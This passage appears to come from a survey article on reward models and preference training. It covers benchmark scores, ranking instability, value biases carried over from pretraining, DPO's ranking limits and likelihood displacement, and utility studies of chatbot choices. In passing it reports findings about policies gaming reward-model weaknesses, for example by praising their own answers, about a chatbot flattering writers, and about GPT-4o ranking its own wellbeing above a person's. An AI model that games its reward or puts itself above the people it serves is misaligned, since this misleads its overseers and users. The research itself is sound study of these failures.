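| Focus | A language model reworded the prompt to produce off-topic responses | 98.4% |
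| Ties | The researchers wrote and checked the questions with help from AI models | 81.2% |

The top model, from Skywork, averaged 84.1 percent. General-purpose chatbots acting as judges scored somewhat lower: Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro got 79.5 percent and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 got 76.5 percent, though both now have successors. Researchers were still using the benchmark in June 2026, for example in *Beyond Rubrics* (2026). Small differences between papers mean little, because scores for the same model vary from paper to paper. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) reports 87.0 percent for the same Skywork model, and 83.0 percent for a smaller one that Malik and colleagues scored at 75.5 percent.

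The part on ties tests the distances between scores as well as their order. Every right answer should outscore every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be wider than the gap between the highest and lowest right answers. For example, one question asks for a color of the rainbow. Scores of 3.0 for red, 2.6 for green and 1.0 for brown meet both conditions. If green scored 1.6, the order would still be right, but the second condition would fail because green would be closer to brown than to red.

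Malik and colleagues chose labels they could check because they regard people's preferences between two responses as partly subjective. For the same reason, they tried to avoid safety prompts where users might disagree about what a model should do. This makes the labels more reliable, but it also leaves out many of the value conflicts where the correct order is hardest to determine, such as the choice between truth and mercy when talking with a sick person.

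The top model's safety results depend heavily on the choice of reference ordering. It picked the right response out of four for 96.7 percent of Malik and colleagues' safety prompts. But in *Preference Instability in Reward Models*, it agreed with human raters on only 61.9 percent of 2,312 pairs from a harmlessness dataset, where guessing would get 50 percent. Some of those pairs are probably close calls and some of the labels are probably wrong, so the accuracy figure does not show how many of the disagreements are the reward model's errors.

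### Matching what a user asks for

Many benchmarks treat the same response as best for everyone. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested whether reward models adapt when users want different things. Zhou and Li had language models write four responses to the same request in different styles, then four new prompts, each suited to one of the responses. In one example, about armed robbery, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition, which suits a terse, formal response, and another asks for an explanation for teenagers at a community workshop, which suits a chatty one.

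The reference ordering in this benchmark comes from language models, because the response counted as best is the one for which a language model wrote the prompt. Other language models filtered the 1,097 groups of responses, and people checked a random fifth of them.

Zhou and Li tested 24 models. Another Skywork reward model had the highest pairwise accuracy, at 69.97 percent. Qwen3-235B, a large general-purpose model that ranked all four responses at once, had the highest best-of-four accuracy, picking the most suitable response for 49.27 percent of prompts. Training with DPO produced a less accurate model than training a separate reward model. Of two models from the same family, the reward model got 62.7 percent of pairs right and the DPO model got 55.4 percent.

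These are failures to match style, even in the test's "safety" section, where Zhou and Li used only harmless prompts and removed refusals. They still matter if assistants should respect what users want. A reward model that often misses an explicit request for plain language may also miss subtler signs of what a person cares about. However, language models wrote all the prompts and responses, and Zhou and Li acknowledge that the results might differ with text from real users.

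### Whether scores predict the trained policy

Benchmark scores predict the results of best-of-N sampling well. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 responses to questions on mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other skills. A reward model's average score on *RewardBench 2* had a linear correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the responses it picked.

The scores are much less informative about reinforcement learning. The same team trained one policy with each of 17 reward models. Very weak reward models produced weak policies, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 percent on the benchmark produced policies of similar quality. Some of the highest-scoring reward models gave markedly worse results in training. These came from a different line of language models than the policy, or had learned from different kinds of prompts than the policy was trained on.

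Accuracy can also mislead because it ignores the distances between scores. According to Malik and colleagues, Razin and colleagues found in 2025 that a reward model's usefulness in training depends partly on how much its scores vary among the policy's own responses. If one reward model scores an honest response 0.01 above a flattering one and another scores it 1 above, both are equally accurate on that pair, but the first changes the policy far less under the same KL penalty. High accuracy also doesn't rule out overoptimisation, because benchmarks contain few of the extreme responses that heavy training can produce.

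Frick and colleagues checked their benchmark against people's opinions of trained models. They used nine reward models to choose training data for nine copies of a small Llama model, trained the copies with DPO, and collected 12,190 human votes on the results. Five copies did better than the original model and four did very slightly worse, within the margin of error. Pairwise accuracy on the human votes best predicted how well a copy did. Measures of how well a reward model ranked whole chatbots, rather than single responses, had almost no predictive value.

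A reward model's scores on its weakest categories of prompt predicted the success of policies trained with it better than its average score did. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area. They also found that, among the top reward models, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to produce worse policies. Nine reward models are too few for precise correlations, but the result is unexpected because the benchmark was meant to identify good reward models. Malik and colleagues suggest that developers may have tuned their reward models to it.

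More recent papers have looked for better predictors of policy quality. In *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025), scores on a multilingual version of RewardBench accounted for less than 10 percent of the variation in quality among policies trained with 17 reward models. Scores on the paper's own benchmark, which tests cultural awareness, accounted for more than 60 percent. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) also reports that its scores correlate more closely with the quality of trained policies than scores on other benchmarks do. For generative reward models, which explain their verdicts in writing, *R-Align* (2026) found that accuracy in picking the right response was a weak predictor of policy quality. A measure that also took account of whether the explanation was sound correlated with policy quality at 0.947 on one dataset.

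Each of the three papers proposed the measure that did best in its own tests, so independent comparisons would be more convincing. *R-Align* does offer a plausible explanation for its result: a reward model can pick the right response for a bad reason, and that reason then misleads the policy on other prompts. This is another form of the problem with invented citations.

### Rankings that change with the wording

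The Skywork reward model with the best pairwise accuracy in RMGAP gave the same order for all three wordings of a prompt 58 percent of the time. Qwen3-235B, which was about as accurate, did so only 16 percent of the time. Zhou and Li attribute the difference to the ranking method, since a model that writes out a whole ranking has to choose one of 24 orders, and small changes in the prompt can change its choice. When Qwen3-235B rated each response separately, its consistency rose to 40 percent but its pairwise accuracy fell from 70 to 58 percent.

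*Preference Instability in Reward Models* examines changes to the responses instead of the prompts. The researchers started with pairs that a reward model had ranked correctly, then added a sentence to each response commenting on its safety or reliability, without changing the rest. On the harmlessness pairs, this reversed the order of 36 and 33 percent of pairs for two Skywork models, and 76 percent for Beaver-7B, which its developers had trained for safety. Paraphrasing the responses reversed between 38 and 53 percent of pairs for the same three models.

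These rates are higher than ordinary rewording would produce, because the researchers looked for wording that caused a reversal. The added sentences were also somewhat relevant, since a warning that a response may be harmful gives a reader who trusts it some reason to rank the response lower. But the researchers attached the warnings to the better responses and the reassurances to the worse ones, and a good judge would have ignored both. A policy could exploit the same weakness to gain reward by learning to praise its own answers.

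The study's most effective repair corrects the reward model's scores without changing the model itself. The correction is based on patterns in the model's internal activity that distinguish altered responses from ordinary ones. For the two Skywork models and Beaver-7B, it restored the right order in 81 to 100 percent of pairs reversed by added text. It restored only 21 to 82 percent of pairs reversed by paraphrasing, probably because paraphrasing spreads small changes across the whole response. It also reversed up to 15 percent of correctly ordered, unaltered pairs.

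### Scoring a whole vocabulary

Benchmarks test a few thousand prompts with a few responses each. Christian and colleagues instead gave ten reward models a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever in one word, which let them rank every possible one-token answer. Nine of the models were in the top twenty on the RewardBench leaderboard in January 2025, and the tenth was the highest-ranked model with 2 billion parameters.

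The rankings differed even between models from the same developer. The small Gemma-based model put "LOVE" first, while a Llama-based model put "freedom" first and "LOVE" fourth. The lowest-ranked entries were mostly slurs and words for violence in the Gemma-based list, and mostly code fragments in the Llama-based list. Christian and colleagues suggest that training for harmlessness had a stronger effect on the first model and training for helpfulness on the second. More common words also tended to score higher in most of the models, which is another sign that the scores measure more than value.

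To compare the models with people, the researchers used EloEverything, a website where visitors see two items from Wikipedia and answer the question "Which do you rank higher?" By January 2025, about 12,500 users had made 1.8 million comparisons of some 7,500 items. The reward models scored the same items as answers to a prompt for the greatest "thing, person, or concept."

They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which, if there are no ties, is

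τ = share of pairs in the same order − share of pairs in the opposite order

A rank correlation of 1 means two rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. The average correlation between a reward model and the voters was 0.29, which means they ordered about 64 percent of pairs the same way. Between two reward models, the average was 0.55, or about 78 percent of pairs. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, but one ranked "Sports bra" first and another the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*.

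Disagreement between models sets a minimum on their average error rate, even without a reference ordering. If the correct ordering ranks one item in every pair above the other, then whenever two models order a pair differently, one of them must be wrong. Two models disagree on about 22 percent of pairs on average, so the average model must be wrong on at least 11 percent. Its error rate could be much higher, because the models may share mistakes. This minimum does not apply if many of the items are equally good or have no correct order.

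Some of the largest differences between the voters and the models were these:

| Item | Voters' rank | Average rank across the models |
|---|---|---|
| Universe | 1 | 320 |
| Gravity | 7 | 320 |
| Electronics | 78 | 3,966 |
| Human sexual activity | 45 | 5,913 |
| Black people | 203 | 6,591 |

The voters' ranking is a poor standard of correctness. The voters were volunteers who don't represent any wider population, they saw pictures that the reward models didn't, and the question didn't specify a criterion for ranking the items. "Universe" and "Gravity" ranked high, which suggests that many voters were judging importance rather than goodness. A reward model that ranked compassion above gravity would agree less with the voters, but it would not obviously be wrong.

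Other differences are harder to excuse. The voters ranked the Holocaust last, while most of the reward models placed it well above the bottom. Among the voters' 100 lowest items, τ averaged only 0.08, which means the models agreed with the voters on about 54 percent of pairs. Among the top 100, τ was still low, at 0.19.

### Negative questions and words for groups of people

Christian and colleagues also asked the models for the best and the worst thing ever. Many tokens scored badly for both questions, and a few, such as "depends" and "impossible", scored well for both. The scores therefore did not measure only how good a thing is, because then the ranking for "worst" would have been the reverse of the ranking for "best".

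This is partly as it should be, because the scores rate answers rather than the things they name. A fragment of code is a bad answer to both questions, while "depends" is a defensible one. But it means that nobody can infer a ranking of values from a single list alone.

The wording of the question also affected where the scores differed most. With the positive questions, most models' scores differed more between mildly and very positive words than between mildly and very negative ones. With the negative question, this pattern reversed on average, although only five of the ten models showed the reversal clearly. Similarly, people asked which of two holidays they would choose tend to pick the one with more attractions, even if it also has more drawbacks, and they tend to pick the same one when asked which to cancel. Developers usually ask raters which response is better, and Christian and colleagues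 suggest that this may leave reward models less able to tell bad responses from terrible ones.

The most worrying results concern words for groups of people. When ranking words for the greatest thing ever, the Llama-based model put "homosexuals" second from the bottom, and the Gemma-based model put a word for Black people near the bottom. Christian and colleagues think this is likely because such words appear mostly in unsafe or rejected responses in the training data, so a reward model learns to penalise the words themselves. Developers rarely document their training data well enough to test this hypothesis.

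A search for the lowest-scoring short answers gives some evidence that reward models can penalize any mention of a group, rather than express contempt for it. The small Gemma-based model gave very low scores to some answers containing "Jews", both for the greatest thing ever and for the worst. If its scores expressed contempt for Jewish people, we would expect the word to score higher as an answer to the second question. A penalty for mentioning the group can still do harm, since a policy trained on such scores may learn to avoid talking about the people concerned.

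### Values inherited from pretraining

A reward model begins as a language model that has been pretrained, meaning trained on a vast amount of text. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, asked how much of a reward model's ranking comes from pretraining. They gave the same ten reward models 54 versions of the question, half positive and half negative. They then looked at how the models ranked words that psychologists had sorted into two groups. *Agency* words, such as "success" and "freedom", concern individual goals, and *communion* words, such as "love" and "friends", concern relationships.

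On the positive questions, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed on the negative questions. Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread, was 0.40 to 0.43. If both sets of ranks followed bell curves, a d of 0.4 would mean that a random draw from the higher set would be higher than one from the lower set about 61 percent of the time. The difference was clearer in the top ten answers, where Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, and Llama-based models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

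With a second list of words, the Llama-based models ranked authority and fairness higher, while the Gemma-based models ranked care, loyalty and sanctity higher. These results are less clear because the differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity went the same way whether the question was positive or negative. If a higher rank reflected a preference for loyalty, loyalty should not also rank higher as an answer to "the worst thing ever".

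The researchers then looked for the same split in the language models underneath. Both the chat versions of Llama and Gemma and the earlier versions, fresh from pretraining, showed it in the probabilities they gave to each word. To find the largest differences between two chat models, the team adapted the log-ratio that DPO uses as an implicit score. If p is the probability that Gemma gives to a word and q the probability that Llama gives to it, the score is

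½ (p + q) × (log q − log p)

The first factor keeps words that both models are extremely unlikely to produce from dominating the result. Suppose Gemma gives "Freedom" a probability of 2 percent and Llama gives it 30 percent. The log-ratio is 2.7 and the score is 0.43. A token with probabilities of one in a trillion and one in a billion has a larger log-ratio, 6.9, but its score is practically zero.

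In the team's first comparison, between two small models, "Freedom" scored highest out of more than 85,000 tokens and "Love" scored second lowest, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of larger and smaller models from the two families, and the gap tended to grow with model size.

Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma model, using identical data and settings to rule out differences in the comparisons. With about 77,000 comparisons from Skywork's dataset, the gap between the two models was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training, and then stayed roughly constant. With a second dataset, they varied the number of comparisons from 13,000 to 106,000. More data reduced the gap, and roughly 100,000 comparisons were needed to largely remove it.

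Two results suggest that 100,000 comparisons is not a general threshold. Reward models that the team built from Qwen, another family of language models, still differed from those built from Llama and Gemma after that many comparisons. A pair of reward models from other developers still showed a striking gap after more than 630,000. Their training method deliberately preserved much of the original language model, which may have preserved its leanings too.

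Raters almost never choose between "freedom" and "love", so a reward model orders such words largely by what it learned before it was trained on raters' choices. Neither order is clearly a mistake, because the two values may be on a par or their order may depend on the person. Yet in these experiments, a developer's choice of base model partly determined which scored higher.

### What one-word answers can show

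Tests with one-word answers can compare reward models on every possible answer under the same conditions, so they can't miss the worst cases through selective sampling. They are good at revealing differences between models and unexpected penalties on particular words.

Scores for single words are weak evidence of how a reward model would rank responses when values conflict. A model that scores "honesty" above "kindness" may still score a kind lie above a blunt truth when it evaluates full responses to a grieving father. Single words are also unlike most of the text that raters compare, so the model has to extrapolate a good deal to score them. The 2025 study also searched for high-scoring answers of several words and found similar themes, but many of these answers were ungrammatical strings that a policy would be unlikely to produce. Neither study trained a policy to test whether scoring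 "freedom" above "love" affects a chatbot's advice.

It is also uncertain how far the findings extend to the leading chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, because those companies have not published the reward models behind them. Those models may have learned from far more comparisons, which could weaken the influence of pretraining. But they are probably also built on much larger language models, and among the public reward models the gap between "freedom" and "love" tended to widen with size. Some other large developers have released reward models, although Christian and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no major company or nonprofit laboratory had openly done so. The Allen Institute for AI has released several, including some that Malik and colleagues trained, and Frick and colleagues tested one released by Nvidia.

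## What rankings trained language models show

Developers care about a reward model's ranking mainly because it shapes a policy, and the trained policy has rankings of its own. Its *probability ranking* orders responses by how likely the policy is to produce them. Its *choice ranking* is the order implied by its answers when asked which of two options is better. These rankings can differ. For example, a chatbot might pick the candid reply to the short story whenever it is asked to compare replies, but still flatter most of the writers who send it their work.

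### Which response is more likely

Preference training should make a model more likely to produce preferred responses than rejected ones. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) measured how often this happens, which it calls ranking accuracy. Most of the models tested scored below 60 percent on common preference datasets. The models are from 2023 and early 2024, so the figures are dated, but researchers still use and study the methods used to train them.

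The team also calculated how accurate each model would have been if training had reached its theoretical best. This accuracy depends on the penalty strength β, so the table gives the median over a range of β values. All the figures come from one dataset, AlpacaFarm.

| Model | Ranking accuracy | Ideal | Accuracy adjusted for length | Ideal adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 42% | 99% | 54% | 98% |
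| Tulu 2 7B DPO | 42% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 40% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
| Gemma 7B IT | 40% | 93% | 54% | 73% |

The ideal figures come from the exact solution that DPO rearranges, written here as the odds of the preferred response against the rejected one. If p is the share of raters who chose the preferred response, then

final odds = starting odds × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

Suppose the preferred response starts out 100 times less likely than the other, and 75 percent of raters prefer it, which gives odds of 3 to 1. With β = 1, perfect training multiplies the starting odds by 3, to 3/100, so the preferred response is still much less likely than the other. With β = 0.1, it multiplies them by 3¹⁰, or 59,049, which makes the preferred response about 590 times as likely as the other. The raters' choices are the same in both cases, so the developer's choice of β determines which response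 ends up more likely.

The ideal figures are probably too high. When every rater prefers the same response, the formula gives infinite odds, so the researchers replaced a share of 1 with a number just below 1. If only a few people judged a pair, their unanimity is weak evidence that nearly everyone would agree. But the gap of 19 to 59 percentage points is probably too wide for this to explain all of it.

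Length explains part of the gap. A language model multiplies the probabilities of successive tokens, so longer responses are less likely, and raters tend to prefer longer ones. Suppose every token has a probability of one half, and the preferred response has 60 tokens while the other has 40. Before training, the preferred response is 2²⁰ (about a million) times less likely. With β = 0.1 and 75 percent of raters in favour, perfect training still leaves it about 18 times less likely. Adjusting for length removes this effect, but the models still reach only 53 or 54 percent. The adjusted figure is hard to interpret because nobody knows how to generate text from length-adjusted probabilities.

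### Why DPO rarely reverses an order

DPO trains a policy to improve on its starting model, and a policy can improve a great deal on a pair without getting it in the right order. Let c be the natural logarithm of how many times more likely the starting model was to produce the rejected response. Chen and colleagues prove that the policy ranks the pair correctly only once its DPO loss on that pair is no higher than

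log(1 + exp(−βc))

Every pair begins with a loss of log 2, or 0.69. For the responses of 60 and 40 tokens, with β = 0.1, the loss has to fall to 0.22 before the order changes. If the preferred response were 100 tokens longer instead of 20, the loss would have to fall to 0.001. A drop from 0.69 to 0.30 would look like good progress on a training chart but leave both pairs in the wrong order.

The researchers trained Pythia 2.8B on the HH-RLHF dataset. When the model performed best on held-out data, it had corrected fewer than 10 percent of the pairs it originally ranked wrongly. The loss fell mostly because the model widened the margin on pairs it already ranked correctly. Longer training corrected more pairs, but by then the model was overfitting. Because of this limit, *FocalPO* (2025) concentrates training on the pairs that a model already ranks correctly.

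DPO can also break an order that better training would keep. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with three responses, worth 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single adjustable number, and changing it to make the first response more likely makes the second less likely. With ten comparisons of each pair, DPO correctly makes the second response the most likely, and the average value is 1.17. With 50 comparisons of the first and third responses and only five of each other pair, DPO makes the second response the least likely, and the average falls to 0.895, below the 1 that choosing at random would give. The paper's own method, AuxDPO, keeps the right order. The conflict is less stark in real language models because they have billions of adjustable numbers, but they also have far more responses to rank.

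### Why low accuracy need not mean bad answers

Ranking accuracy is measured on pairs of responses that somebody else usually wrote. A policy will almost never produce either response word for word, and users see only what it does produce, so Chen and colleagues don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. They compared it with win rate, the share of cases in which a judge, here GPT-4, prefers the policy's response to a baseline. Both measures rose early in DPO training, but once the model had moved far enough from where it started, ranking accuracy kept rising while win rate fell.

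*Preference learning made easy* (2025) shows that a policy can rank every pair in its training data correctly and still produce the worst response almost every time. Suppose response A is slightly better than B, and both are far better than C. The starting model produces A 60 percent of the time, B 40 percent and C never, so raters only compare A with B. A policy that produces A 0.9 percent of the time, B 0.1 percent and C 99 percent still ranks that pair correctly. It also has a lower DPO loss than the starting model, because the odds of A against B have risen from 1.5 to 9.

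### When the preferred response becomes less likely

That example doesn't show that training would actually find such a policy. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found milder versions of the problem in real models. They studied likelihood displacement, in which training lowers the probability of the preferred response as well as the rejected one. Because probabilities must add up to 1, some other response becomes more likely. This is harmless if that response is about as good as the preferred one, but can be disastrous if it means the opposite.

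In their simplest experiment, they trained each model on a single prompt that called for a one-word answer. Training OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never" cut the probability of "No" from 85 percent to 1 percent, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. Training Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" cut the probability of "Yes" from 99 percent to 3 percent, but much of the lost probability went to variants such as lowercase "yes".

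This happens because of how language models score words. A model represents each word as a list of numbers and the text so far as another list. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results to get the word's score. Training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" shifts the text's list towards the list for "No" minus the list for "Never". Both words are negative, so this difference can point towards "Yes". In the invented example below, each word's list has two numbers, and the difference between "No" and "Never" is (1, 1).

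| Word | Affirmative | Common | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 2 | 1 | +3 | 5% | 76% |
| No | −2 | 1 | −1 | 85% | 24% |
| Never | −3 | 0 | −3 | 10% | 0.4% |

The model has learned the comparison between "No" and "Never" very well. "No" was 8.5 times as likely as "Never" before training and is now about 63 times as likely, but the model now usually answers "Yes".

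The same thing happened when the team trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to refuse unsafe requests. Its refusal rate on a standard set of these requests fell from 74.4 percent to 33.4 percent. A developer who checked only whether the policy ranked preferred refusals above rejected responses could have missed the drop.

Razin and colleagues trace displacement to pairs whose responses look alike to the model. If u is the sum of the lists that the model computes while reading the preferred response, and v the same sum for the rejected one, their similarity score is

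u·v − u·u

where the dot means multiplying entry by entry and adding up. Removing the pairs with the highest scores prevented the fall in refusals, and worked better than adding a term to the loss that directly rewards the preferred response. This creates a difficulty for anyone who wants to teach a model one value at a time. The cleanest evidence about honesty comes from two responses that differ in nothing else, and a model may represent such a pair as nearly identical.

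Later work confirms that the problem is common and offers several remedies. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found displacement on test data as well as training data. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) proves that a DPO step raises a response's probability when the response truly wins more often than the policy's current probabilities imply, and gives no signal about responses that never appear in the data. Displacement seems to do serious harm in mathematics. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) points out that only a few responses to a math problem are correct, so probability taken from a correct response is likely to move to a wrong one.

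One family of remedies changes the penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting model. Let t be a response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the starting model. The usual KL penalty averages t × log t over the starting model's responses, and this quantity is lowest when t is about 0.37. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) proves that a penalty can resist displacement only if the quantity it averages is lowest at t = 1 or above, so the KL penalty cannot. Meeting this condition may not be enough, but a new loss that meets it reduced displacement in tests, mainly on one model and one dataset. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes much of the displacement to a few tokens whose probability collapses, and reports that adding a term to the loss keeps preferred responses about as likely as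 before.

Researchers disagree about what to do with the troublesome pairs. Razin and colleagues successfully filtered them out, but *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) argues for keeping them and training on them differently, and its method beat earlier remedies on one dataset. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) argues that one popular remedy, which penalises the policy whenever a preferred response becomes less likely, still has DPO's basic limitations. Most of these comparisons come from the people who proposed the winning method, so it's too early to say which method is best.

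### Asking models to choose

A policy's choice ranking is easier to collect, because researchers can ask about anything they can describe. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models about 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They presented two outcomes at a time and asked which state of the world the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked every question with the outcomes in both orders and usually repeated it ten times.

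They then fitted a version of Thurstone's model in which each outcome has an average utility μ and its own spread σ:

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the fitted utilities predict choices left out of the fit, one ranking describes the model's choices well. As models became larger, these predictions improved, and the utility of a gamble came closer to the average utility of its results. The chance that three outcomes formed a cycle fell below 1 percent in the largest models.

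This is good evidence that larger models answer such questions more consistently, but consistent answers can still be wrong. Mazeika and colleagues found rankings they considered shocking. They calculated from GPT-4o's choices that the model would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, and about ten Christian lives for one atheist life. The model also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

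To get these exchange rates, they described the utility of N lives in each group by a curve,

U(N) = a × ln N + b

and looked for the numbers of lives at which two groups' curves gave the same utility. This step can turn a mild preference into an extreme rate. Suppose a is 0.3 for both countries and every spread is 1. Ten times as many lives then adds 0.3 × ln 10, or 0.69, to the utility. A model that picks one Japanese life over one American life 69 percent of the time has the same gap of 0.69, so its exchange rate is ten to one. But this imaginary model would also choose to save ten Americans instead of one only 69 percent of the time. The dramatic rate would come partly from its poor grasp of numbers.

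### Wording and forced choice

Forcing a model to choose can produce a hierarchy that it would not otherwise express. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare lives from different countries on a scale. When the scale had five points, including a neutral midpoint, GPT-4o valued all the lives equally. Without the neutral point, a hierarchy of countries appeared.

A consistent lean towards one country is still evidence of some preference, because an indifferent model that always picked option A would split evenly when asked in both orders. The preference may be so slight that the model would have rated the options equal if allowed. The lean is much weaker evidence that the model would sacrifice ten people for one. Mazeika has also said that letting models reason before they answer brings the exchange rates much closer to one to one.

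The original team tested whether wording mattered by translating the questions into six other languages, adding typing errors, rephrasing the question, changing the labels and placing it inside software logs. The utilities from these variants correlated strongly in both GPT-4o and its smaller version. But a correlation across very different outcomes depends mostly on large differences, such as that between an asteroid strike and a free kayak. It could stay high even if the small differences between nationalities changed or vanished.

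Deployment context may affect a model's rankings more than typing errors do. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that changing this context shifted a model's ranking of countries. The paper then repeated the utility test with 50 outcomes in different contexts, fixing the outcome "no change" at zero to give the scores a common reference point. If rankings change with context, a test under one prompt may not describe the model's rankings in other contexts.

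Language models can also be inconsistent when asked for amounts instead of choices. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) examines systems that ask a language model what a person would pay for things. If the model estimates that the person would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another, it should also estimate that they would pay $10 to swap the second for the first. The paper compares such answers with the best-fitting set of utilities and concludes that no single set can faithfully summarise them.

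### One noisy ordering or several

Inconsistent choices could come from a single ordering with random noise, or from several orderings that apply at different times, just as three raters, each with a consistent ranking, can together produce a cycle. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tried to distinguish these explanations in seven openly available models with 7 to 35 billion parameters.

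They gave the models four tasks, each with 50 items, and asked about every pair:

- which of two jokes is funnier
- which of two people a self-driving car should sacrifice, using cases from a public experiment called the Moral Machine
- which of two US cities has more people
- which of two radioactive isotopes has the longer half-life

Each pair appeared in both orders, under four versions of the prompt, with random letters as labels.

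The test relies on strong stochastic transitivity. If A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A's win rate against C should be at least the larger of those two rates. For example, if A beats B 70 percent of the time and B beats C 80 percent of the time, A should beat C at least 80 percent of the time. If A beats C only 60 percent of the time, the shortfall is 20 percentage points.

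Chance alone will produce some shortfalls. To estimate their size, the researchers fitted the best rising curve linking win rates to gaps in Borda count, simulated 1,000 datasets from it, and compared the average shortfall in the simulated data with the average in the real data. In nearly every case, the real average was larger than a single noisy ordering would produce. This held even when they looked at one prompt and one order of presentation at a time, so changes in wording were not the cause. The excess ranged from 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 on city populations, which is detectable but hardly matters, to 9 points for OLMo 3 on the Moral Machine.

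The test rules out a single ordering only if the noise is equally large for every item. Suppose A, B and C have average scores of 1, 0.5 and 0, and that A's score has a standard deviation of 3 while the other two have standard deviations of 0.1. Then A beats B 57 percent of the time, B beats C almost always, and A beats C only 63 percent of the time. That is a large shortfall, even though the average scores follow a single ordering. The model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted allows for this kind of unequal noise.

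Cycles are harder to explain as noise, because when the noise is independent and bell-shaped, the item with the higher average always wins more than half the time. The researchers found cycles, including one in GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI. It chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman over the athlete.

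### Fitting several orderings at once

Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture model with up to five orderings, which they call components. For each comparison, the mixture first picks a component k, with a probability equal to that component's weight. The component then either tosses a coin, with probability α, or follows the Bradley-Terry formula with its own scores θ:

P(i over j) = α/2 + (1 − α) / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − θⱼ)))

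The coin toss is there because models often decline to choose between people and then pick at random.

The researchers counted components using the exponential of −Σ w log w, where w is each component's weight. This is 1 if a single component has all the weight and 5 if five share it equally. They also fitted the mixture to human answers from the Moral Machine and found components with weights of 59, 26 and 15 percent, for a count of about 2.6. An asterisk in the table marks a fit that did not converge properly.

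| | Moral Machine | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64* | 2.99 | 4.08 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49* | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 1.88 | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.97* |
| Humans | 2.57 | – | – | – |

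Adding components to the mixture never worsens its fit to the data, so the team also tested it on pairs it had not seen. The mixture predicted these as well as or better than a single ordering in most cases, with the largest gains on the Moral Machine and half-lives. The gains were small or absent on jokes and cities, although the table lists several components for five models on jokes and four models on cities, so some of those components may not be real.

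On the Moral Machine, the largest human component ranked children and pregnant women above executives and criminals. The next largest roughly reversed this order, favoring doctors, executives and people who obeyed the crossing signal. Gemma 4 had a single ordering, which resembled that of the largest human component (rank correlation 0.68). Gemma 3, an earlier and smaller model from the same family, had an overall ranking almost unrelated to Gemma 4's (0.06), and its components matched neither of the two main human ones.

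An overall ranking can hide differences among the components it averages. Two models may have similar average rankings even though some of their components conflict, and models that disagree on average may still share a component. A user who asks a question once gets an answer from whichever component is active, so two people with the same dilemma may get advice based on opposite priorities.

These findings are compatible with the high accuracy that Mazeika and colleagues reported, because they counted a prediction as right if it matched the option that a model picked more often. Chawla and colleagues tested predictions of how often an option wins, and a single ranking can be badly wrong about that even if it correctly predicts the usual winner of most pairs.

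### What a known order reveals

Only one ordering of cities by population is correct, so multiple components on that task reflect mistakes rather than different reasonable points of view. Denver is the 19th largest city in the United States, but two of DeepSeek-R1's components, with a combined weight of 41 percent, placed it third among the 50 cities, and the largest component placed it 41st. Averaging these ranks would give a result close to the correct one only by luck.

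Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion, and distinguish it from the value pluralism they see in the moral task. The distinction is plausible, but the choices alone don't establish it. The same method found about three components in DeepSeek-R1's choices about cities and nearly five in its Moral Machine choices. If the conflicting orderings of cities come from muddled knowledge, the conflicting orderings of whom to sacrifice might come from muddled reading of the cases. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that nothing yet independently confirms what the components are, and that correlated noise could produce a similar pattern.

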